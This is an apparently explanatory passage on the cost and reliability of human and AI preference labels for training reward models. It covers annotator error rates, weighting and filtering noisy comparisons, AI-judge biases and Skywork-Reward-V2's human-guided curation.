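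Her account also suggests why careful work can be hard to sustain. The first project stopped two days after she joined, and the vendor then cancelled it. The second offer arrived on a Sunday, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. This is one person's experience, but annotators who may suddenly lose a project have good reason to work as many hours as they can, even when they are tired. Cancelling a project also wastes any calibration its annotators had received.

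### The price of a usable label

The price per label depends on the hourly rate and the time each label takes. The price per usable label also includes the cost of labels the developer discards. Neither price accounts for errors in the labels the developer keeps. Dividing the price per usable label by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate of the kept labels, gives a rough price for the equivalent of one clean label.

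The table uses invented figures to compare hurried generalists, careful generalists and specialists. Generalists earn $20 an hour and specialists $90, but the developer pays $30 and $135 because the vendor takes a share. Hurried annotators take two minutes per label and careful ones eight. The developer discards a quarter of the hurried labels and 5 per cent of the rest. Among the labels kept, the flip rate on everyday topics is 25 per cent for hurried labels and 10 per cent for the others. On a specialist topic, it is 40 per cent for hurried generalists, 35 per cent for careful generalists and 10 per cent for specialists.

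| Annotator | Per label | Per usable label | Per clean-label equivalent, everyday topic | Per clean-label equivalent, specialist topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried generalist | $1.00 | $1.33 | $5.33 | $33 |
| Careful generalist | $4.00 | $4.21 | $6.58 | $47 |
| Careful specialist | $18.00 | $18.95 | $29.61 | $30 |

The specialist's label costs 18 times as much as the hurried generalist's but is slightly better value on the specialist topic. This result is fragile, because if hurried generalists flip 38 per cent of labels on that topic instead of 40, their price falls to about $23. A developer therefore needs to measure flip rates by topic before deciding whom to hire, since an average over the whole dataset would hide the differences between topics. The careful generalist is the worst value on the specialist topic, because extra time doesn't much help someone who doesn't know the subject.

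### Users as unpaid annotators

Ordinary users are the cheapest source of labels. Visitors to Arena vote without pay, and ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two responses. Users know what they meant by a question, but they have little reason to read both answers closely. Lambert shows a ChatGPT comparison in which the two responses had almost the same content, so even a careful choice would have been noisy. Many votes are also unusable for other reasons, as *Rufus-Air* found with its Arena pairs.

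The usual checks don't work here, because the company doesn't choose the questions and can't make users answer them twice. Cai and Li instead judge users by how often they prefer the stronger of two models. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the models. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70 per cent of the time, separating them from people who click at random takes about 60 votes per user, with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. If they prefer it 98 per cent of the time, about five votes are enough. But when one model nearly always wins, the votes provide little information about what people like, and Cai and Li note that very unequal pairs can harm DPO training.

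The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. In one version, a fifth of the users paid attention 20 per cent of the time and the rest 98 per cent. Keeping only the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive raised the DPO-trained model's win rate over the starting model from 63 to 67 per cent on UltraFeedback prompts, and from 67 to 73 per cent on HelpSteer3 prompts. The (1 − 2ε)² rule also predicts a gain, because all 20,000 labels are worth about 13,600 clean ones, while the 16,000 from attentive users are worth about 15,400. When attentiveness varied more gradually between users, the win rate rose from 58 to 64 per cent on UltraFeedback prompts but only from 67 to 68 per cent on HelpSteer3 prompts.

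In this experiment, a reward model made the choices for attentive users, and inattentive users guessed. Real users who skim may instead favour the longer or better-formatted response. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, the method will rate those users as attentive and keep their votes.

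## Which comparisons should be discarded or given less weight?

Even well-run annotation produces some labels that are less reliable than others. Discarding the less reliable ones can improve the reward model, because the standard loss gives every label the same weight. It doesn't save annotator time, because the developer has already collected and paid for the labels.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 labels on similar, close pairs. Half come from careful annotators with a flip rate of 10 per cent, and half from hurried annotators with a flip rate of 40 per cent. At a flip rate of ε, the remaining signal is 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 for the careful labels and 0.2 for the hurried ones. Weighted equally, the labels have an average signal of 0.5 and are worth 2,000 × 0.5² = 500 clean labels. The careful labels alone are worth 1,000 × 0.8² = 640, so discarding the hurried labels is better than weighting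 all of them equally. Keeping all the labels and weighting each in proportion to its signal, four to one here, is better still, because the set is then worth 640 + 40 = 680 clean labels.

When two groups of labels are the same size, the worse group is worth keeping at full weight only if its signal is at least 41 per cent of the better group's. For example, if the better group has a flip rate of 10 per cent, the worse one needs a flip rate below about 33 per cent. In practice, it is hard to know which labels belong to which group.

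### Are weak preferences less reliable?

The easiest clue to collect about a comparison's reliability is how strongly the annotator says they prefer the response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The team therefore built its reward model on only the 291 of 821 judgments that expressed a clear preference. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to discard nearly two thirds of the data.

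*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a larger test on HelpSteer3. It holds out one annotator's verdict on a pair and checks whether it matches the others, using only pairs on which the others all prefer the same response. The held-out verdict matched 96 per cent of the time when the others' average preference was weak, and every time when it was stronger. But NVIDIA's cleaning probably guaranteed the perfect agreement, since it dropped pairs whose three closest scores were more than two points apart. If two annotators average 2 or more on the three-point scale, a third whose score is within two points of both can't favour the other response.

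A weak preference also differs from a careless one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, close calls can go either way, so an unpredictable label on a near-tie is not an error that needs removing. Dropping near-ties loses information, though less than the number of labels dropped suggests. Suppose the ordinal model described earlier has thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 0.2 in favour of B. Keeping only the verdicts of "better" or "much better" then discards about half of those that name a winner, but only about a sixth of their information about which response is better, because the strong verdicts are right 58 per cent of the time and the weak ones 54 per cent.

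### What Meta left out

For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model and ran DPO only on pairs in which the annotator had marked the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This excluded the kind of label that Llama 2's reward model had predicted only slightly better than chance. The reward model used all the batches collected so far, while DPO used only the latest ones, which limited it to responses that the current policy might still generate.

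Discarding weak labels becomes more expensive as near-ties become more common. If 40 per cent of labels are weak, discarding them raises the cost of each label kept by two thirds.

DPO has a further problem with similar responses. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. If the two share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. Meta added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

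Llama 2's team kept near-ties but dropped safety pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. The team reasoned that people would also prefer the safer response, which suggests that these annotators chose by mistake. Some may have chosen deliberately, for example if the safe response was a needless refusal and the unsafe one carried only a slight risk. Excluding these pairs is therefore partly a decision about what the model should value, whereas Llama 3's rule is mainly about reliability.

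Dropping pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one also makes the remaining data very consistent, because the safe response is always preferred when only one is safe. The final safety reward model ranked 94 per cent of such test pairs correctly, but only 57 per cent when both responses were safe and 60 per cent when both were unsafe. A developer worried about excessive refusals could have a second annotator review the pairs in which the unsafe response was preferred before deciding whether to drop them.

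### High agreement and superficial features

Gooding and Mansoor's 2023 experiment also tests whether pairs with high agreement make the best training data. They drew four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons from OpenAI's 64,832 judgments, using only pairs that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement, and one was selected at random. The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate 13-billion-parameter reward model, but the model trained on the random set was nearly as accurate on 1,267 test pairs.

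They then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for each model's most accurate version, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
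| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summariser and measured how much its summaries overlapped with human-written ones. The high-agreement reward model produced no improvement on two of the three overlap measures, despite its good accuracy. The reward model trained on a range of agreement gave the best results on all three. They suggest that people agree most when one summary is much better, and that a reward model can learn to recognise such differences from superficial features.

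The correlations only partly support that explanation. The high-agreement model was the best at tracking factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality, and the model trained on a range of agreement levels tracked it poorly. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality. The case against the lowest-agreement pairs is much stronger, since they gave the worst results throughout.

The random set had the highest average correlation, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the high-agreement and mixed sets. Filtering for high agreement therefore did no better overall than choosing at random, even though all four sets were the same size and the filtered ones didn't have the usual disadvantage of fewer pairs.

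### Two opposite rules for difficult pairs

More recent work ranks pairs by how difficult they are for a model, without needing several human labels for each pair. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other. They also did this with the halves swapped, repeated the whole process three times, and averaged the results. Training only on the easiest pairs (half of the total for UltraFeedback) raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 per cent compared with ordinary DPO.

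Flipping the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs didn't help, so Gao and colleagues conclude that label errors weren't the main problem. But flipping also wouldn't help if these pairs were near-ties with half their labels wrong, because half would still be wrong afterwards. Gao and colleagues prefer the explanation that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. This is supported by the best share of pairs to keep, which rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. A filter that suits a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could use.

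Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the reverse. They keep the tenth of the data with the smallest gap between the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses. This beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5 per cent of cases, across four datasets and for both reward models and policies. They argue that a pair with a small gap produces a larger training update. As with DOTA, favouring large updates may select annotators' mistakes, because the first pairs selected are those whose labels conflict with the scoring model's ranking.

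The two teams use nearly the same measure but keep opposite ends of the ranking, because Gao and colleagues' loss, −log σ(gap), falls as the gap grows. One difference is that Gao and colleagues' scoring models had trained only on the other half of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used models that had already been through preference training. A pair that is hard for the first kind of model may be easy for the second. It is unclear whether this explains the conflict, so a developer should try both rules on a small training run before discarding anything.

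Difficult pairs, where the two responses have similar ratings, may also need a different kind of training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback by the difference between the two ratings and trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels. Results got worse as the difference shrank. They then trained with DPO on the easier pairs and trained the model to imitate the chosen responses from the 7,387 hardest pairs. This did better than ordinary DPO on three benchmarks.

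That makes sense if both responses are good, because the chosen one is worth imitating even if it barely won. It makes much less sense if both are bad, as in the one-third of Llama 2's safety pairs where both responses were unsafe. A developer would need a separate rating of the chosen response to tell the two cases apart. UltraFeedback's ratings come from AI models, so the results may not apply to near-ties judged by people.

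### What a strict filter removes along with the errors

A strict quality filter on Llama 3's coding data lowered benchmark results, mainly because it removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts, on which the model was least likely to write a perfect answer. The data were demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each response one point for correct code and one for good style, and Meta at first kept only responses with both points. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

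Preference filters could plausibly have the same effect. If two models both fail a hard prompt, the annotator may have no strong preference, and a rule that drops weak preferences would then remove the prompt. If annotators report ties or weak preferences more often in some languages than in others, the same rule also changes the mix of languages. Before training, a developer can compare the mix of topics, languages and prompt difficulty with and without the filter.

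Suspect labels can also be flipped instead of discarded. *Skywork-Reward-V2* flips some labels, and people agreed with 92 per cent of the flipped ones in a check.

### Learning a weight for each comparison

Instead of deciding in advance which pairs are good, a developer can measure which ones improve the reward model. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) traces this approach to work from 2018 and 2019 that used a small, clean dataset to set the weights of a larger one. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, apply it to 155,577 votes from Arena. Their method works as follows:

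1. Give every vote a weight of 1, and multiply its loss by that weight.
2. Train the reward model for part of a run, typically 5 to 10 per cent of it.
3. Measure the reward model's loss on a set of trusted comparisons.
4. Work back through the training steps to calculate how that loss would have changed if each vote had counted slightly more.
5. Raise the weights of votes that would have lowered the loss and reduce the others, but never below zero.
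6. Continue with the next part of the run. At the end, start the reward model again but keep the weights.

The fourth step is easiest to see for a single training update. Giving vote i slightly more weight changes the trusted loss by approximately

−η × (gᵢ · g_trusted)

per unit of weight, where η is the learning rate and the two g's are the gradients of the loss on that vote and on the trusted set. If a vote pushes the reward model in the direction that the trusted comparisons call for, the product is positive and more weight lowers the loss. A vote for a padded answer pushes the model towards rewarding length. If the trusted comparisons often favour short, correct answers, that vote loses weight. Earlier methods stopped at one or a few updates, but Driss and colleagues found that working back through longer stretches gave much better results.

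In the main test, the trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or checked against correct answers. Weighting the Arena votes cut the loss on another 6,796 comparisons from the same sources by 15 per cent, to 0.578. The unweighted model's loss was about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by always giving the two responses even odds. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so accuracy may have improved by less or more than 15 per cent.

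The team compared this with methods that score each vote's usefulness and keep only the best. The strongest, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619 when it discarded only a tenth of the votes. When three such methods kept just a tenth, their losses were between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing at even odds. The shorter response had won in 40 per cent of the original votes, but in 81 per cent of those that one of these three methods kept. The experiment doesn't establish that this shift caused the poor results, but it shows that an automatic filter can replace one length bias with the opposite one.

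Weighting also helped with plainly bad votes. The team added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These harmed the unweighted reward model, especially when there were few genuine votes. Weighting restored performance in almost every case, and the flagged votes lost weight during training.

The results for AI labels were similar. The team combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with Arena's voters 68 per cent of the time. The mixture did worse than the human votes alone with equal weights, but better than either source alone with learned weights.

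The trusted comparisons could instead be used directly as training data. The team tested this with 33,000 Arena votes and different numbers of science and coding pairs. For every number of pairs, reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave the best results. A developer may therefore need only a few hundred very careful labels to set the weights, though the method adds a lot of computation. Some of that computation can be reused for larger models. A simple formula that predicts a vote's weight from its text, learned on a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a subset of the votes, also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on the full set.

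### What if the trusted set is wrong?

The quality of the weights depends on the trusted comparisons used to set them. In each experiment, the trusted and test comparisons came from the same sources, so the 15 per cent improvement applies to a reward model specialised in science and coding. The same weights might make the model worse at judging poems or advice, because votes on those subjects seldom lower the loss on coding questions and so get little weight.

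A trusted set can also be too small for the number of weights. When the team used 3,000 expert-level Arena comparisons to set 155,577 weights, the first few updates improved results on unseen pairs, but later ones only reduced the loss on the trusted set. All the methods used a separate set of 100 comparisons to decide when to stop, which limits this problem, but it is harder to limit for rare topics. If drug interactions make up 1 per cent of 3,000 trusted comparisons, 30 labels largely determine how much the votes on that topic count.

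Random mistakes in the trusted labels mainly make the weights less precise, but a bias shared by the trusted annotators gives more weight to comparisons that match it. If they favour long answers, votes for long answers gain weight throughout the larger dataset. A test set labelled by the same people would show an improvement, so the developer needs test labels from a different group.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) sets the weights without trusted labels, based on how consistent the model's preferences are when the prompt is reworded. This could reduce the influence of erratic labels, but like asking annotators the same question twice, it can't detect a consistent preference for longer responses.

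## Can AI labels supply the volume while people supply the quality?

People can carefully label a small set of response pairs and leave the rest to a reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to compare two responses. The human labels can guide the AI judge, as well as set the weights for a larger, noisier dataset.

AI feedback dates from 2022, when Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model picks the better of two responses by following written principles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels but helpfulness from human ones. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. However, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes research suggesting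 that many of the gains from AI feedback came from using a much stronger model as the judge.

### Low noise, high bias

The same paper describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias. If AI errors were random, AI labels would be the better buy because of their low price. Suppose a human label costs $1.30 and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while an AI label costs one cent and is wrong 25 per cent of the time. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, a dollar spent on human labels buys the equivalent of about half an error-free label, while a dollar spent on AI labels buys the equivalent of 25. The AI labels would remain the better buy until about 46 per cent of them were wrong.

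An AI judge's errors are mostly systematic. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had an open model judge each pair of responses 32 times, with the two responses in random order. On pairs about helpfulness, an average of 92 per cent of the votes agreed with the majority. Asking the same judge again therefore removes little error, and a reward model trained on its verdicts also learns its systematic errors.

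Stronger AI judges are less biased overall, though the improvement is uneven. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures how susceptible judges are to 12 biases. The overall susceptibility rate was 35.2 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model, and 10.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had an overall rate of 12.3 per cent but 30.5 per cent for length bias.

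### What the same money buys

Most comparisons of human and AI feedback use equal numbers of pairs, which leaves out the main advantage of AI labels, their low cost. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave both the same budget. They put a human pair at $1.30, based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers. A synthetic pair, including an AI-written conversation and two responses, cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

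The team trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters to imitate the chosen responses, then trained them further with DPO. Another AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Spending up to $1,000 on human data from HelpSteer3 barely helped. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 human pairs, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates were 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with human data.

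This is strong evidence about whole datasets but weaker evidence about labels, because the datasets also contained different responses. A recent open model wrote the synthetic responses, while the human summarisation data came from OpenAI's 2020 project. A model that imitates the chosen responses benefits from better writing, regardless of who chose them. Another of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, won 41 per cent of comparisons before any training but only 20 per cent after training on 230 human-labelled summaries, and it needed about 6,000 to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the small training set damaged a skill the model already had. The old summaries may also have been worse than the model's own.

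The evaluation may also favour synthetic data, since the AI judge that scored the results could share biases with the one that supplied the labels. Two authors checked the scoring judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one author on 72 per cent of comparisons and with the other on 76 per cent, while the two authors agreed with each other on 80 per cent.

On average, no mixture of human and synthetic data beat the better of the two sources used alone. The team split $13,000 in several ways, spending 95 to 99 per cent on human data. Even at 99 per cent, the money bought more synthetic pairs (about 12,700) than human ones (9,900). However, all the pairs counted equally, and Driss and colleagues also found that human and AI labels worked well together only with learned weights. Neither result rules out using human labels to improve the AI labels before training.

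### How Skywork divided the work

The leading laboratories don't disclose their mix of human and AI labels, so the most detailed account of such a division comes from an open project. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, published in 2025 by researchers at Skywork AI, started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 per cent of them included prompts or responses written by AI models. The first stage went as follows:

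1. AI models described each pair in a first pool. They recorded the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, which qualities a user would want, and how to judge that particular pair.
2. Annotators labelled a small, varied set with the help of these notes. They had to use a search engine to check facts and could consult AI models, but they made the final decision themselves.
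3. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
4. Software looked for unchecked pairs similar to those on which the reward model had done badly.
5. Several AI models labelled these new pairs, after seeing similar pairs with human labels as examples. Each model voted several times, and the team then combined the verdicts across models.
6. The team added the new labels and started another round.

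The number of similar pairs retrieved in the fourth step depended on p, the probability the reward model gave the correct choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the software retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.95. Most of the new labels therefore went to pairs similar to those where the reward model had given the correct choice a low probability.

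After eight rounds, the first stage had produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a separate reward model on the human-labelled pairs alone, then kept a public pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. This left 26 million pairs.

### What the human labels added

The team tested this filtering on an earlier version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data gave almost no improvement, while curated data kept improving the reward model, with the largest gains in the second stage. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 per cent of the mixture, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reproducing that result would cost more than buying 290,000 labels, though, because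 earlier human and AI labelling had determined which pairs were kept.

Most tests of individual steps cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. In that round, curation by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

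The help annotators had mattered just as much. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. With the AI-written notes the score was 72.1, and with search engines and other tools as well it was 74.2. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before the test had differed by up to 0.6 points. That difference could explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling, but it is too small to explain the 3.2-point gain with all the tools.

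One experiment ran for all eight rounds, and AI judges did better in it. Filtering with AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance, raised the score from 71.0 to 74.2, while the guided version reached 79.0. When the team also reversed labels that appeared to be wrong and put those pairs back, the guided version reached 83.0 and the unguided one 74.5. AI-only curation can evidently achieve more than the single-round figure suggests, but it fell well short of the guided process. The strongest reasoning models of the time were too expensive for the team to use throughout, so today's judges might narrow the gap.

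The team also relabelled its human-checked pairs using several methods. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each method matched the original human label.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| AI judges with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| AI judges with human curation and similar examples | 93 | 84 |

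People beat unguided AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones, which supports using people mainly for matters of taste. Guided AI judges did better than unaided people on both, but the comparison somewhat favours the AI judges because the original annotators had used AI tools to produce the labels that served as the answer key. Skywork's annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the process has been tested less on the questions where people disagree most.

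The curated data also improved policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average to 40.9, while training with an older Skywork reward model more than three times the size raised it to 34.4.

### How many labels did people check?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of each human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The paper also says that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. That is consistent with the weekly rate, but 500,000 labels would have taken three to five years at that pace. The true number was probably closer to 100,000, or one for every 260 pairs in the final dataset.

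At the stated prices, 80,000 to 120,000 labels would cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Other developers should expect to pay more, because several of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay and, if the most expensive labels were also the slowest, those labels paid 70 cents for five minutes, or $8.40 an hour. For planning, the paper suggests 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a guided AI label and 1 cent for each pair in the automatic stage.

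### Do several AI judges correct one another?

Using several AI judges would be a cheap substitute for human checks if they made different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the mistakes overlap. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. Ten judgments from five small open models, each with two styles of instruction, had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5.

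More accurate judges had more errors in common. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was wrong 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent if their errors had been independent. Wrong answers in the benchmark may explain part of the overlap, since three judges who chose correctly would all be marked wrong.

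On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models averaged 71 per cent, and their majority verdict scored only 68 per cent. Strong judges therefore replace people much better on some subjects than on others, and agreement among the judges doesn't indicate which subjects those are.

Using judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its majority-vote accuracy from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent on the safety pairs, and from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on RewardBench 2. The three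 strongest models alone still did better on RewardBench 2, at 93.3 per cent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

### Subtracting the bias

A trusted human set can also correct the training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels generally leaves the bias in place. Their version of DPO has the AI judge label the human-labelled pairs too, and then uses

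loss on the AI-labelled set − (loss on the human-labelled set with AI labels − loss on the same set with human labels).

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI judge's bias distorts the loss. If different models wrote the responses in the two sets, the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble those in the AI set.

How much AI labels add to a human-labelled sample depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response. An AI judge prefers it in 60 per cent of a very large set of pairs. On 1,000 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge prefers it 60 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. The developer therefore subtracts 5 points from the judge's figure for the large set, which gives 55 per cent. The human labels alone give the same estimate, so the AI labels only make it more precise. If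 the judge and the annotators disagree on 10 per cent of individual pairs, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 2,500 human labels. If they disagree on 25 per cent, it is no more precise than the 1,000 human labels alone, unless the developer gives the AI labels less weight.

An AI judge and a single annotator commonly disagree about 25 per cent of the time, so the correction may add little precision on noisy preference data. Xia and colleagues nevertheless report that it outperforms simple mixtures on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, and produces a model that performs close to one trained entirely on human labels. More careful human labels would probably increase the benefit, because annotators' errors cause part of the disagreement.

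### Which pairs should go to a person?

Human labels are most useful on pairs that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find those pairs. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred response above the rejected one. A large positive gap suggests that the label fits a pattern found throughout the data. A large negative gap suggests a mistake, so the method reverses the label. People label the pairs with slightly less negative gaps, where the reward model still tends to give the rejected response the higher score. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable.

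The team tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, with human labels for only 6 and 7 per cent of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the DPO-trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
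| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

With the same number of human labels, selected pairs did better than random ones on both tasks. The selected labels also beat a full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy pairs. A fairer comparison would have applied the same cleaning to the human labels. With selection alone, reward-model accuracy on the conversations was 75.8 per cent after five rounds, compared with 87.7 per cent when the method also gave human labels extra weight and removed doubtful AI labels.

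The saving of 93 to 94 per cent may be hard to repeat. The best reward model matched 91.8 per cent of the test labels for the conversations. Banerjee and colleagues report that annotators agreed only 63 per cent of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data. At that rate, the agreement formula implies that even a perfect reward model would match about 75 per cent of single labels, so the test labels were probably much more predictable than freshly collected ones. The human labels also already existed, whereas in a live project people would have to judge a higher share of difficult pairs, which would take longer and lead to more mistakes.

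A reward model can be uncertain about a pair because the responses are nearly equal or because its training data contained nothing similar. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, distinguish these cases and send only the unfamiliar pairs to a stronger AI judge. This worked better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The distinction should matter for human annotators too, because a careful label on an unfamiliar pair can teach the reward model something new, while one person's verdict on a near-tie is close to random.

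Other methods let an AI judge decline to answer. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) accepts only verdicts above a confidence threshold, which guarantees, with high probability, a chosen rate of agreement with people on the accepted pairs. It passes the rest along a series of judge models. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts if new pairs resemble those used for calibration. That resemblance weakens as the policy changes, so a developer would need fresh human labels to recalibrate. The guarantee also limits only how many errors occur, so they could all favour longer answers.

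Passing doubtful pairs to another AI judge may achieve little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judging model's confident errors. Routing by uncertainty also never sends confident errors to a person. A developer can look for them by having people label a random sample of the pairs the judge labelled with high confidence. If 5 per cent of those verdicts are wrong, 500 human labels should reveal about 25 errors, enough to notice if most of them favour the longer response.
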